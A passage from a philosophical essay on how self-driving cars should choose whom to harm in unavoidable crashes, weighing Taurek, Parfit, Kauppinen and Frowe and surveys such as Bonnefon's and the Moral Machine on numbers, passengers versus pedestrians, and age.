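This leaves open whether the number of deaths matters in itself. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argues that it doesn't. He uses Foot's case, in which a scarce drug can save either five patients or one patient who needs all of it, whom Taurek calls David. Most people think that whoever has the drug should save the five.

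Taurek first supposes that the drug belongs to David. The five could tell him that their deaths would be worse than his, but he could fairly ask, "Worse for whom?" Their deaths would be worse for them, and his own would be worse for him. Taurek thinks David does nothing wrong if he takes the drug himself. If David may put his own survival first, someone else who owns the drug may also give it to him, as long as she has no special obligation to the others. So nobody has a duty to save the five simply because there are more of them.

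If the owner of the drug has no favourite, Taurek would have her toss a coin, so that all six people have an even chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other. He thinks counting people treats them like objects. If a fire threatens six equally valuable objects, it makes sense to save five rather than one, because the five are worth more to their owner. But when a person dies, Taurek cares about what that person loses, and none of the five loses more because four others die too.

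A car that followed this principle in the barrier case would toss a coin, and the expected number of deaths would be two rather than one. Taurek isn't committed to this, because he writes about giving aid, not running people over. He also makes exceptions for contracts and other special obligations. According to Pomona College's class notes on the essay, he discusses islanders who have bought a rescue boat together. If they agreed beforehand that it should go to the larger group, the captain has a reason to follow that policy; otherwise, the captain should toss a coin. So even Taurek could accept a car that saves the greater number if the people at risk had agreed to it in advance, though the walker may not have.

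Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replies that David's permission is agent-relative. It lets David put his own life first because it is his, but it doesn't let a stranger put David's life first. Most people think that a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life. Parfit points out that if this permission extended to everyone, someone who could save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm, without losing anything herself, would be free to save the arm. Taurek accepts this consequence. Few other people would, and the consequence is a good reason to reject his argument.

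Taurek also says he cannot understand what the sum of different people's pains is supposed to be. Parfit points out that a person can sensibly say that having fifty headaches would involve more suffering than having one. "More suffering" means the same thing when fifty people have one headache each, and it doesn't require anyone to feel the total. He finds a similar confusion in C. S. Lewis, who observed that when two people have toothaches of intensity *x*, nobody suffers a pain of 2*x*. That is true, but the two toothaches still involve more suffering than one.

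Parfit grants that tossing a coin has some merit because it gives David a chance, but he thinks the lives of the five outweigh this. David has the bad luck to need the whole drug, and tossing a coin can only transfer bad luck to other people. Saving the five also shows no less concern for David than for anyone else, because, as Parfit writes, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more."

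A further reason against tossing a coin applies to cars. If each of the four people in the barrier case was equally likely to be the passenger, saving the greater number already gives them equal prior chances of dying. A coin toss would raise everyone's chance from 1/4 to 1/2. Tossing a coin is more attractive when people's positions were not a matter of chance, as with someone who always walks.

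One can give numbers some weight without always saving the greater number. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, thinks philosophers have wrongly assumed that one must either save the greater number or toss a coin. One intermediate option is a weighted lottery. In the barrier case, the car could save the three pedestrians with probability 3/4 and the passenger with probability 1/4, which gives 1.5 expected deaths.

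### Breaking the tie

The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have defended a way of favouring the larger group that doesn't add up people's welfare. Suppose a car must kill either its passenger or one pedestrian. Their claims to be saved are equally strong, so they balance, and tossing a coin would be fair. If a second pedestrian is standing beside the first and the car still tosses a coin, it does exactly what it would have done without her. She can complain that her life made no difference to the decision, although the other two lives did. To give her life the same importance as theirs, the car has to let her presence break the tie. In the barrier case, one of the three pedestrians balances the passenger, and the other two break the tie.

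This argument compares people one at a time, and rests on the claim of the person whom a coin toss would ignore rather than on a total. It doesn't depend on anybody suffering a combined loss, or even on three deaths being a worse outcome than one, so it is harder for Taurek to dismiss.

Michael Otsuka has objected that the argument combines claims after all. The second pedestrian's claim is no stronger than the passenger's, so the two would tie if she were alone in the road. Her claim wins only when combined with the first pedestrian's. A supporter of weighted lotteries can add that she would also make a difference if the car responded to her presence by raising the pedestrians' chance of survival from 1/2 to 2/3, so her complaint shows only that her presence must affect the decision, not that it must settle it.

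The objection about lotteries seems the more serious of the two. A defender of the tie-breaking argument can answer that, under a lottery, two people will sometimes die so that one can be saved, and that an equally strong claim has already offset the passenger's. This answer is persuasive, but it assumes that a second death is a strong reason against an option. Like Taurek's and Parfit's arguments, the tie-breaking argument is about whom to save, so it doesn't show that a car may kill a bystander to save others.

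### Adding up separate people

Rawls objected to addition more broadly in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons. A woman can sensibly accept a painful operation this year for better health next year, because she is the one who benefits. If someone imposes a loss on her to benefit other people, she gets nothing in return. On this view, a theory that simply adds up gains and losses treats a society as if it were one person.

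The complaint is most convincing against a theory that would impose one grave loss to prevent many trivial ones. For example, a rule that counted a headache as a millionth of a death would have the car kill one person to spare slightly more than a million people a headache. The loss-minimising rule never does this, because headaches have no effect on *D*. Nor would it have a car kill someone to save any number of legs. Ignoring injuries was a fault in the earlier example of the lost legs, but it also keeps the rule from sacrificing a life for many minor benefits.

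The complaint has much less force when every loss is a certain death, as in the barrier case. Parfit describes a position on which we may have a stronger reason to prevent one much greater harm than to prevent any number of much smaller ones, but numbers still count when the harms are equal. Someone who takes this position can respect the separateness of persons and still save three people rather than one.

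The complaint applies again when people's chances of dying differ. In the earlier example of the car rounding a bend, swerving gives a cyclist a 0.9 chance of dying, whereas braking gives no pedestrian more than a 0.5 chance. If the car compares people one at a time, the cyclist has the strongest claim and there is no tie to break. The rule still has the car swerve, but only because it adds up the risks to different people, which gives 1.0 expected deaths for swerving and 1.2 for braking.

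A defender can reply that these risks result in real deaths. In a hundred such crashes, braking would kill about 120 people and swerving about 100. She can also return to the ex ante argument, since a person equally likely to be any of the six people has a 1/5 chance of dying if the car brakes and a 1/6 chance if it swerves. But that calculation describes an imaginary person who could be any of the six. For the actual cyclist, swerving raises the chance of death from zero to 90 per cent.

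## Passengers and pedestrians

The loss-minimising rule gives a person's life the same weight whether they are inside or outside the car. In the barrier case, the car kills its one passenger to save three pedestrians, and in the pavement case it kills one bystander to save five passengers. If the car in the barrier case had three people in it and only one pedestrian ahead, it would run the pedestrian over.

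Different people object to each verdict. A buyer may feel that the car in the barrier case betrayed its passenger, but accept the pavement verdict, which protects passengers. Someone who thinks that riders should bear the risks of riding will accept the barrier verdict and find the pavement verdict outrageous. Changing the weight given to passengers cannot satisfy both critics, because the buyer wants it higher and the other critic wants it lower.

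### The case for favouring passengers

In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a manager of driver assistance and active safety at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine *Car and Driver* that the company's future self-driving cars would put their occupants first. "Save the one in the car," he said. The remark drew much criticism, and the parent company, Daimler, soon issued a statement, which appears in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*. Daimler said that the magazine had misquoted him and that the company had made no decision in favour of occupants. It added that neither programmers nor machines may weigh the value of human lives, and that German law forbids deciding for one person and against another. Its engineers were working to keep cars out of such dilemmas altogether. Daimler did not specify in the statement what a Mercedes would do in the barrier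 case, where the car must take some path even if it doesn't weigh lives.

Von Hugo's own reason, as quoted in Fortune (2016), was that if the car sacrifices itself, nobody knows what happens afterwards to the people it has spared, "so you save the ones you know you can save". The loss-minimising rule already allows for this uncertainty. Suppose that when the car in the barrier case swerves, each of the three pedestrians still has a probability *q* of dying, perhaps because another vehicle hits them. Then *D*(swerve) = 1 + 3*q* and *D*(stay) = 3, so the car should protect its passenger only if *q* is more than 2/3. With one passenger and one pedestrian, any doubt about the pedestrian's safety is enough to favour the passenger. But uncertainty is often a reason to protect the pedestrians instead, because passengers have seat belts and airbags and may well survive a crash into a wall at a speed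 that would kill a pedestrian.

Another argument appeals to self-preservation. Many people think that a driver may stay on course to save her own life, even if several pedestrians die as a result. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, allows that a driver might have a special permission to put her own life first, but argues that a third party who controlled the car remotely would not. The programmer is in the third party's position, because she isn't in the car either. Parfit made the same point about David's drug when he argued that a person's permission to favour himself doesn't pass to strangers.

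Furey and Hill (2020), in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, use a similar permission to argue that buyers' wishes and morality don't really conflict. In one of their cases, a runaway trolley will kill five strangers unless you divert it onto your own four children. Most people agree that you may choose not to divert it. That is surely right about parents, but a car company doesn't have a parent's relationship to its passengers.

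The best argument for favouring customers is probably the company's relationship with them. A firm that takes money to carry people safely owes them sound brakes, careful testing and an honest account of the risks. Whether it may also kill other people to save them is a separate question. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* describes a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital down a very narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. If the car stops, the delay will kill the passenger, and if it continues, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks the car must stop, and finds any view that let it drive on "utterly implausible". This passenger has as strong a claim on the company as any customer could have, but the claim still doesn't entitle the company to run someone over.

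The loss-minimising rule gives the right answer here only because it excludes deaths outside the crash. If it also counted deaths caused by delay, it would require an ambulance carrying two dying patients to drive over the pedestrian.

### The case for favouring people outside the car

Helen Frowe, a philosopher at Stockholm University, thinks that manufacturers should program cars to protect innocent bystanders. In an interview for Quartz's *Should driverless cars kill their own passengers to save a pedestrian?*, she says that someone who decides to get into a self-driving car is "imposing the risk". If a car must kill either its four adult passengers or one pedestrian, she thinks the passengers should die. She thinks killing the pedestrian would be justified only if it saved more than ten adults, "maybe a busload". Her view implies that the pavement verdict is wrong, because the car saves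 only five people.

*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (Davnall, 2019) quotes lecture examples from Woollard that make the choice harder. In one, a tree falls in front of a car carrying five passengers. One pedestrian is walking on the right-hand pavement, and a crowd of schoolchildren is waiting for a bus on the left. The loss-minimising rule sends the car right, into the pedestrian, whereas Frowe's view sends it into the tree if the passengers are adults. Yet the passengers have done nothing reckless, and the tree is as much bad luck for them as the car would be for the pedestrian.

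Kauppinen offers the fullest argument that riders should bear the risk. In his example, Jerry keeps his self-driving car in good repair, but through freak circumstances it goes out of control and heads for Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit her or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to travel by car, he should have known that this might one day endanger somebody, and he could have avoided it without unreasonable sacrifice. Janey made no comparable choice. Kauppinen concludes that the harm should fall on Jerry, because it is unfair for one person to suffer for a risk that another chose to take. He doesn't blame Jerry and considers his responsibility slight. Since the car can randomise, he suggests that it might give Jerry a 4/5 chance of bearing the danger and Janey 1/5.

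One objection, from the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, is that Jerry did only what every other user does and was simply unlucky. Kauppinen replies that it can be fair for Jerry to bear the harm even if bad luck means he isn't to blame. This is a good reply, but the argument also depends on riding carrying more than a negligible risk of forcing such a choice. Kauppinen says that Janey isn't responsible, although the situation wouldn't exist without her, because the risk from sunbathing in a park is negligible.

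A ride in one of the safest current self-driving cars poses a very small risk to pedestrians. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports seven crashes over that distance in which a pedestrian was injured, or about one every 39 million miles, including any that were the pedestrian's fault. A five-mile ride has roughly a 1 in 8 million chance of involving such a crash. A rider who would otherwise have driven herself has probably made pedestrians safer by taking the taxi.

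Slight responsibility could still matter when all else is equal, as it is between Jerry and Janey. But it is much less plausible that slight responsibility could outweigh four extra deaths, let alone nine. So Frowe's high threshold must rest mainly on her other premise, that we have "pretty stringent obligations not to kill people".

Her view of children supports this reading. She agrees that children in a car are not responsible for the danger, but still thinks it wrong to kill one pedestrian to save two of them. She thinks it would take more than two children to justify the killing, though fewer children than adults. Kauppinen's argument gives no reason to put a child passenger at a disadvantage, since he would minimise serious harm where nobody is responsible for the danger. In the barrier case with a child as the only passenger, he would apparently reach the same verdict as the loss-minimising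 rule, that the car should swerve and kill her. Many people will find that much harder to accept than the original verdict, although the pedestrians' claims are just as strong.

In another of Woollard's examples, a car carrying a mother and her child must either hit three drunk pedestrians or swerve into a wall. Leaving aside whether the pedestrians' drunkenness weakens their claims, the mother chose the journey and the child didn't, but swerving would endanger them both.

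Hired robotaxis raise a different difficulty because the rider chooses to make the trip, but the company chooses the software, maintains the car and takes the fare. If responsibility for the risk determines who should bear it, much of the burden belongs to people at the company, who will not be in the crash. Some riders also have little choice. Kauppinen fully excuses a driver who is the only way to get a heart attack victim to hospital in time, and a blind person with no other practical way to get to work might have a weaker excuse of the same kind.

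### When the car is only passing by

Passengers have a stronger complaint in a case that the debate usually neglects. Woollard discusses a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians while a driverless car is nearby. Suppose the car could save the crowd by putting itself in the way, but its own passenger would die. The loss-minimising rule, taken literally, requires the car to do so.

Woollard doesn't think it is too demanding to require empty cars to prevent deaths in this way whenever it is permissible, because a car's body doesn't belong to the car as a person's body belongs to her. The requirement seems excessive when there is a passenger inside. The complaint is that other people are using the car that contains her, and her body goes wherever the car goes. Woollard points out that the passenger doesn't have to do anything, so the usual complaint about demanding too much of people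 doesn't quite fit.

This complaint is weaker in the barrier case, because there the passenger's own car is about to kill someone. Woollard herself thinks that when a driver's car is heading for a bystander, it matters that the driver would count as killing him. A defender of the loss-minimising rule could therefore limit it to crashes in which the car is already a threat. The limited rule would save fewer lives, and its defender would have to admit that how a death comes about can matter more than the number of deaths. But the unlimited rule makes every passenger a potential rescuer without her consent, and it is hard to believe that buying a ticket commits her to this role.

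### What people approve of and what they would buy

A car that might kill its owner could be hard to sell. Bonnefon and colleagues investigated this in six online surveys between June and November 2015. The 1,928 participants were American residents on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and each received 25 cents.

| Study | Participants | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
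| 1 | 182 | Should a car sacrifice one passenger rather than kill ten pedestrians? | 76% thought this more moral |
| 2 | 451 | The same, for between 1 and 100 pedestrians | Approval rose with the number saved, from 23% for one pedestrian |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a relative is riding with you? | Median of 19 out of 100 for a car that minimises deaths, 50 for one that protects passengers |
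| 4 | 267 | How would you share 100 points among programs? | A car that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a car with and without such a law? | Median of 21 with the law, 59 without |

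Participants' moral approval of minimising casualties was fairly robust. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), the median answer in the first study was 85. Even when people imagined a family member in the car, they rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality. They were unwilling to impose the sacrifice by law on either software or human drivers, though less so for software. In the final study, participants were much less likely to consider buying a car regulated by the government in this way.

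Hardly anyone could buy a self-driving car in 2015, so the survey answers are guesses about an unfamiliar product. The respondents also may not represent the American public. Bonnefon and colleagues themselves warn that such attitudes may not last. In *Driverless Cars and the Trolley Problem*, Adams complains that the surveys approached people as drivers or passengers and never sought pedestrians' views.

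*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports a later study in which Frank and colleagues asked people to judge dilemmas as passengers, pedestrians or observers. Those judging as passengers were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most of them still preferred to sacrifice the passenger. This fits badly with the 23 per cent approval in the second 2015 study, so opinion about one-against-one cases seems to depend heavily on how researchers present them.

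Later experiments give more support to the preference for saving more people. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, put people in a virtual car and found that they generally spared the larger number, in a series of dilemmas that included self-sacrifice. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, also reported that people were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves, and were willing to swerve onto a pavement if this saved more lives. These experiments support the 2015 findings about what people consider moral. They don't test whether the same people would pay for a car that might sacrifice them, and participants risked little by steering into a virtual wall.

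### Could imposing the rule cost lives?

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude from their results that a law imposing the loss-minimising rule could increase the total number of deaths. Such a law might put people off self-driving cars, so that they go on driving themselves. If self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers, the extra deaths in ordinary crashes could outnumber the lives that the rule saves in dilemmas. Someone who wants to minimise deaths overall would then have a reason not to impose the rule, even though it minimises them in each crash.

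The argument depends on how many journeys the law would deter. Let *b* be the rate of serious crashes per mile for human drivers, *r* the rate for self-driving cars, and *f* the fraction of self-driving miles that the law would return to human drivers. The law then adds *f* × (*b* − *r*) serious crashes for each mile that self-driving cars would have driven without it. It can prevent at most (1 − *f*) × *r*, which would require every remaining self-driving crash to be a dilemma that the rule made harmless. Even on this very generous assumption, the law does more harm than good whenever *f* is greater than *r*/*b*.

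Waymo reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, so *r*/*b* is about 5 per cent. When Waymo was driving just over 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year, these rates implied about two serious crashes a year for its cars and about 44 for human drivers over the same distance. If a law shifted a tenth of those miles back to human drivers, it would cause about four extra serious crashes a year and could prevent at most two.

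In reality, the rule would prevent far fewer. If it prevented one in a hundred of the remaining serious crashes, deterring just one mile in 2,000 would be enough for the law to do net harm. An effect a tenth as large as the fall from 59 to 21 in the sixth survey would exceed even the 5 per cent threshold, though that fall should not be read as a forecast of sales.

These figures should be read with care because they are the company's own, count crashes rather than people, and exclude motorways. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo doesn't give a separate figure for deaths because it hasn't yet driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. Some people who gave up robotaxis would take the bus, which would reduce the harm. But the argument holds without a 95 per cent reduction. If the cars only halved serious crashes,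 and the rule prevented one in a hundred of the rest, deterring about 1 per cent of miles would still be enough to cancel the rule's benefit.

Delaying self-driving cars could lead to many deaths because ordinary crashes are common. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, puts American road deaths at about 115 on an average day. If self-driving cars eventually halved that number, each month's delay would lead to about 1,700 more deaths.

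The premise that the rule would deter people from using self-driving cars is weak, especially now that many people hire these cars instead of buying them. Someone calling a taxi presumably cares about the price and the wait, and can't choose the car's crash software. If every robotaxi has to follow the same rule, a passenger can avoid it only by travelling with a human driver, which, according to Waymo's figures, makes a serious crash much more likely. Doing so would be foolish even for a passenger who cared only about herself.

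Frightened people do make foolish exchanges, though. Slotkin recalls a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, when stalled Waymo cars made the local news although nobody was hurt. A taxi that drove its passenger into a wall would get far more attention. So the argument still holds for hired cars, but it now depends on publicity, which can also be a reason to protect pedestrians. The reaction to von Hugo's remark suggests that a passenger-first policy would also reduce public trust. A robotaxi company needs cities to tolerate its cars, and most people on a city's pavements are not its customers at that moment.

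Even where the argument succeeds, it gives passengers no stronger moral claim than anyone else. It recommends a concession to them to save more lives overall, and the concession should end once people accept cars without it.

### Letting each passenger choose

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, try to avoid the problem by letting the user choose. They fear that many people would refuse to use cars with a compulsory impartial setting, and that manufacturers, if free to choose the setting, would favour passengers to sell more cars. Their imaginary knob has three positions. In the altruistic position the car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, in the egoistic position it always sacrifices others to save its passengers, and in the impartial position it minimises deaths. If no passenger is in danger, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

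In a more refined version, the setting varies continuously. The user gives a passenger's life a weight of *x*, and everyone else's lives then have a weight of 1 − *x*. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving gives the only passenger a 0.5 chance of dying, and staying on course gives one pedestrian a 0.7 chance. The weighted expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for staying, so the car stays on course. Under the loss-minimising rule, which corresponds to a setting of 0.5, the car would swerve.

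Other views also fit roughly on this scale. Frowe holds that killing one pedestrian is justified only if it saves more than ten adult passengers, which corresponds to a setting below 1/11 (about 0.09).

Contissa and colleagues argue for the knob partly on legal grounds. A human driver who saves her own life by harming others can often plead necessity, but a programmer who makes the same choice for her probably can't. If the user sets the knob, she makes the choice herself and can perhaps plead necessity. She might still have to pay compensation, and her insurance would presumably cost more if she chose the egoistic setting.

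Kauppinen's objection to this is persuasive. A driver in an emergency can spare a stranger only by accepting almost certain death, whereas someone setting a knob in her driveway has to accept only a minute chance of dying, so we can reasonably ask much more of her. An egoistic setting would also have the car steer at a bystander to save its user, which goes beyond what most people would allow a driver to do. The knob also brings back the prisoner's dilemma that Gogoll and Müller described. Higher insurance premiums might discourage egoistic settings, but they would also let rich people buy priority over pedestrians.

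A knob that turned only from impartial to altruistic would avoid most of these objections, and Kauppinen does not object to people choosing to sacrifice themselves. It would suit an adult travelling alone, but two strangers in a shared taxi might want different settings. A mother who chose the altruistic setting would also be choosing it for the child beside her.

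## Children and adults, and what the public says it wants

The loss-minimising rule counts a child the same as an adult. If a car must kill either a girl of eight or a man of forty, each action has one expected death, so the rule favours neither. In the age case, where staying on course kills one eight-year-old and swerving kills two people aged eighty, the car stays on course and kills the child. Someone who accepts that a car may sacrifice its passenger could still object to this, because a person who dies at eight seems to lose far more than a person who dies at eighty, and the rule ignores that difference.

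### Counting years instead of lives

The life-year rule does take account of it. The software multiplies each person's probability of dying by the number of years that person could otherwise expect to live, and adds up the results:

*Y*(*a*) = *p*₁(*a*) × *e*₁ + *p*₂(*a*) × *e*₂ + … + *p*ₙ(*a*) × *e*ₙ

Here *e*₁ is the first person's remaining life expectancy, and the car takes the action with the lowest total. In Britain and the United States, an eight-year-old can now expect to live roughly 72 more years and an eighty-year-old about nine. For the age case this gives:

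*Y*(stay) = 1 × 72 = 72

*Y*(swerve) = (1 × 9) + (1 × 9) = 18

So the car swerves and kills the two old people. Small errors in the figures don't matter, because the decision would change only if each of the two had more than 36 years left to live, which is about what a 45-year-old can expect.

The rule doesn't always favour children, though. Two forty-year-olds have about 82 years left between them, so the car would kill the child to save them. But it would drive into seven eighty-year-olds, who have 63 expected years between them, to save one eight-year-old. Anyone who finds this excessive could give the child a smaller weight, say that of three old people. The car would then still save the child in the age case, but it would kill the child to save four eighty-year-olds. It is hard to see why three would be the right number.

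Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, a review of crash ethics from an engineer's point of view, says that current systems can't reliably detect people's ages and can't always count the people in front of them. This is a problem for both rules, but a worse one for the life-year rule, which needs ages as well as a count. Hölzer also points out that children are harder for sensors to detect because they are small. A car whose formula ignores age may therefore hit children more often than adults because it notices them later. Engineers who want to treat children equally have to measure how well the car detects them.

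### The case for sparing the child

The simplest argument is that the child has more life to lose. Unlike most arguments for saving the greater number, it doesn't require adding up different people's losses. Taurek refused to do that, but he cared about what each person stands to lose. The child stands to lose about eight times as many years as either of the old people, so if the car compares people one at a time, the child's claim is stronger than each of theirs. A non-consequentialist who opposes adding up losses can therefore object to the verdict in the age case as strongly as a utilitarian can.

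Another argument is based on how many years people have already lived. The philosopher John Harris described it in *The Value of Life* (1985) as the "fair innings" argument, after a batsman's turn at cricket. On this view, some span of life, perhaps seventy years, is a reasonable share. Someone who dies before reaching it has been cheated, and any years beyond it are a bonus. In the age case, only the two old people have had their fair innings.

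This argument often agrees with the life-year rule. But suppose the car must kill either a twenty-year-old woman who will die of an illness within a year or a healthy man of 75 who can expect twelve more years. The life-year rule favours saving the man, while the fair innings argument favours saving the woman because she has lived far fewer years. If all that matters is whether a person has reached seventy, the fair innings argument doesn't distinguish a child of eight from an adult of forty. A graded version, in which a person's claim weakens with each year lived, would favour the child and avoid treating people of 69 and 71 very differently.

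Harris also gave an opposing argument. People who want to go on living all lose the same thing when somebody kills them, the rest of their lives, and nobody knows how long that would have been. On this view, an old man who values his last nine years as much as a child values her seventy-two has an equal complaint. This is partly right, since we don't treat murder as less serious when the victim is elderly. But it is hard to believe that the number of years makes no difference. Someone choosing between dying tomorrow and dying in nine years would think the nine years mattered a great deal, and would think the same about another sixty-three.

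Some people would spare children because they are less responsible for being in danger. A child passenger, for example, didn't choose the journey. This reason applies when the adults on the other side chose to impose a risk, or when a child has run into the road without understanding the danger. It doesn't apply in the age case if the two old people are walking along the pavement, because they aren't responsible either.

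### Equal worth and age discrimination

Critics of these arguments say that people have equal worth at every age, and that a car that steers toward old people treats them as worth less. A defender can answer that she is comparing losses, not people. A nurse who treats a crushed hand before a sprained finger doesn't think the first patient is a better person. This is a fair answer for anyone who accepts that death is a greater loss at eight than at eighty.

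The charge of discrimination needs a different reply. Most people would be appalled by a car that chose its victims by race or sex, and the objection is that choosing them by age is no better. The usual reply, which the philosopher Norman Daniels developed for health care in the 1980s, is that everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. A rule that favours the young over the old therefore moves risk from one part of each person's life to another, whereas a rule that favours white people over black people benefits some people throughout their lives at the expense of others.

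The age case shows why a person might want this. Suppose crashes like it happen regularly, and everyone runs the same risk of being the child when young and one of the old people later. If cars spare the child, a person is twice as likely to die in such a crash over her lifetime, because each crash kills two people rather than one. But she loses only a quarter as many expected years of life, because each crash takes 18 years rather than 72. Many people would accept that exchange for themselves and their children. The ventilator experiments by Huang, Bernhard and colleagues suggest the same.

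The reply doesn't cover people who are already eighty when the rule comes into force. The rule disadvantages them, and they never had its protection as children. This unfairness would fade over the following decades, but the people it affects have little time left in which to be compensated.

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, an essay against using surveys of crash dilemmas to program cars, Jaques writes that "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy," so we should ask what sort of world a rule would create if every car followed it. She imagines a supermarket car park in which children dart about safely while cars swerve away from them and into the elderly, who would soon have to stay at home. She asks the right question, but her example is misleading because the rule would apply only when a car couldn't avoid killing someone, and a car that can brake for a child at parking speed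 has no reason to hit anyone. On Waymo's figures, crashes that injure pedestrians are so rare that the rule would hardly change an old person's risk. Old people might still resent a law that named them as the ones to hit, and might go out less because of it.

The last objection is that a car that weighs age will end up weighing health and disability. This seems to me decisive against the life-year rule in its pure form. If remaining years of life are what matter, a young man with a serious heart condition, or anyone whose disability shortens life, counts for less than a healthy person of the same age. Women outlive men in almost every country, so the rule would also favour a woman over a man of her own age. A legislature could tell engineers to use one table for everybody, based only on age. That would prevent the problem in practice, but a supporter of the life-year rule would have no good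 reason to consider age and ignore the rest. The fair innings argument is less vulnerable to this objection because it counts the years people have lived, and a disabled woman of thirty has lived as long as any other woman of thirty.

A more modest proposal would use age only to break ties. The car would always take the action with the fewest expected deaths, and would favour the child only when two actions had the same total. In the age case, it would still save the girl of eight rather than the man of forty. This avoids the objection that a car would kill seven people to save one, though the objection about discrimination still applies.

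### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of public opinion on these dilemmas is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened in June 2016. Visitors saw a drawing of a self-driving car about to crash, with two possible outcomes, and clicked on the one they preferred. Each session had 13 crashes. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed the results, which by then included 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

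The crashes varied in nine ways, and each crash varied in at least two of them, so a single answer is hard to interpret. If a visitor saves a girl who is crossing legally and kills an old man who is crossing illegally, the visitor may be responding to age, sex or lawbreaking. The researchers separated these factors with conjoint analysis, which averages over a very large number of varied scenarios. The young characters are sometimes in the car and sometimes in the road, sometimes crossing legally and sometimes not, and so are the old ones. Over millions of crashes these other differences even out, so any remaining gap between how often visitors spared the young and how often they spared the old is the effect of age.

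That gap was 0.49. If one side was young and the other old each time, visitors spared the young in about 74.5 per cent of crashes and the old in about 25.5 per cent. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the gaps for all nine factors:

| Visitors tended to prefer | To | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing humans | Sparing pets | 0.58 |
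| Sparing more people | Sparing fewer people | 0.51 |
| Sparing the young | Sparing the elderly | 0.49 |
| Sparing people crossing legally | Sparing people crossing illegally | 0.35 |
| Sparing people of higher status | Sparing people of lower status | 0.35 |
| Sparing the fit | Sparing the less fit | 0.16 |
| Sparing women | Sparing men | 0.12 |
| Sparing pedestrians | Sparing passengers | 0.10 |
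| Staying on course | Swerving | 0.06 |

These preferences partly fit the loss-minimising rule. Visitors cared a lot about how many people died, and only slightly about whether the victims were inside the car or whether the car had to swerve. But they cared about age almost as much as about the number of deaths, and the rule ignores age.

The averages only indirectly suggest what visitors would do in the age case, where saving the child means one more death. The average effect of numbers, 0.51, matches the effect of having two extra people on one side, but the age case has only one extra person. If one extra person counts for less than two, age probably mattered slightly more than the additional death. The public might then be split on the age case, with a lean towards saving the child.

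Preferences about age also varied between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, which produced three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a Southern cluster made up mainly of Latin America, France and French overseas territories. The third, Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. People in individualistic cultures more strongly preferred saving the greater number. The preference for saving the young was weaker in collectivistic cultures, which emphasise respect for older people. Respondents from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. The slight preference for pedestrians over passengers was about the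 same in all three clusters.

Individual differences within the sample were much smaller. 492,921 participants gave their age, sex, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Older and younger respondents both preferred to spare the young, so the result is unlikely to be simply young people voting for themselves.

The players were volunteers who happened to find the website, so they don't represent the population of any country. Awad and colleagues argue that the results nevertheless track known cultural differences. The further a country's culture is from that of the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, the more its players' answers tended to differ from Americans' (the correlation is 0.49). This is some reassurance about the comparisons between countries, but it doesn't show that a country's players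 answered as its average adult would.

Awad and colleagues don't say that governments must follow the visitors' preferences. They note that in 2017 a German ethics commission ruled out distinctions by age. They advise officials who take the same view to be ready to explain it and to expect a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children.

### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gave visitors no option to say that cars should ignore age. A visitor who thought so could only try to ignore age in her own choices. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this design made people seem to want unequal treatment when they don't. They point out that a website that made people choose between killing black and white pedestrians might well find a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

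In their first study, they asked people in the United States and Britain directly how cars should be programmed, and analysed the answers of the 2,352 who passed the attention checks. One group had to choose, for example, between killing children to save elderly people and killing elderly people to save children. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of children and elderly people equally. In the first group, 96.1 per cent chose to save the children. In the second, only 22.2 per cent did, and 77.3 per cent chose equal treatment. The change was even greater for sex. In the first group, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, while in the second, 97.9 per cent chose equal treatment.

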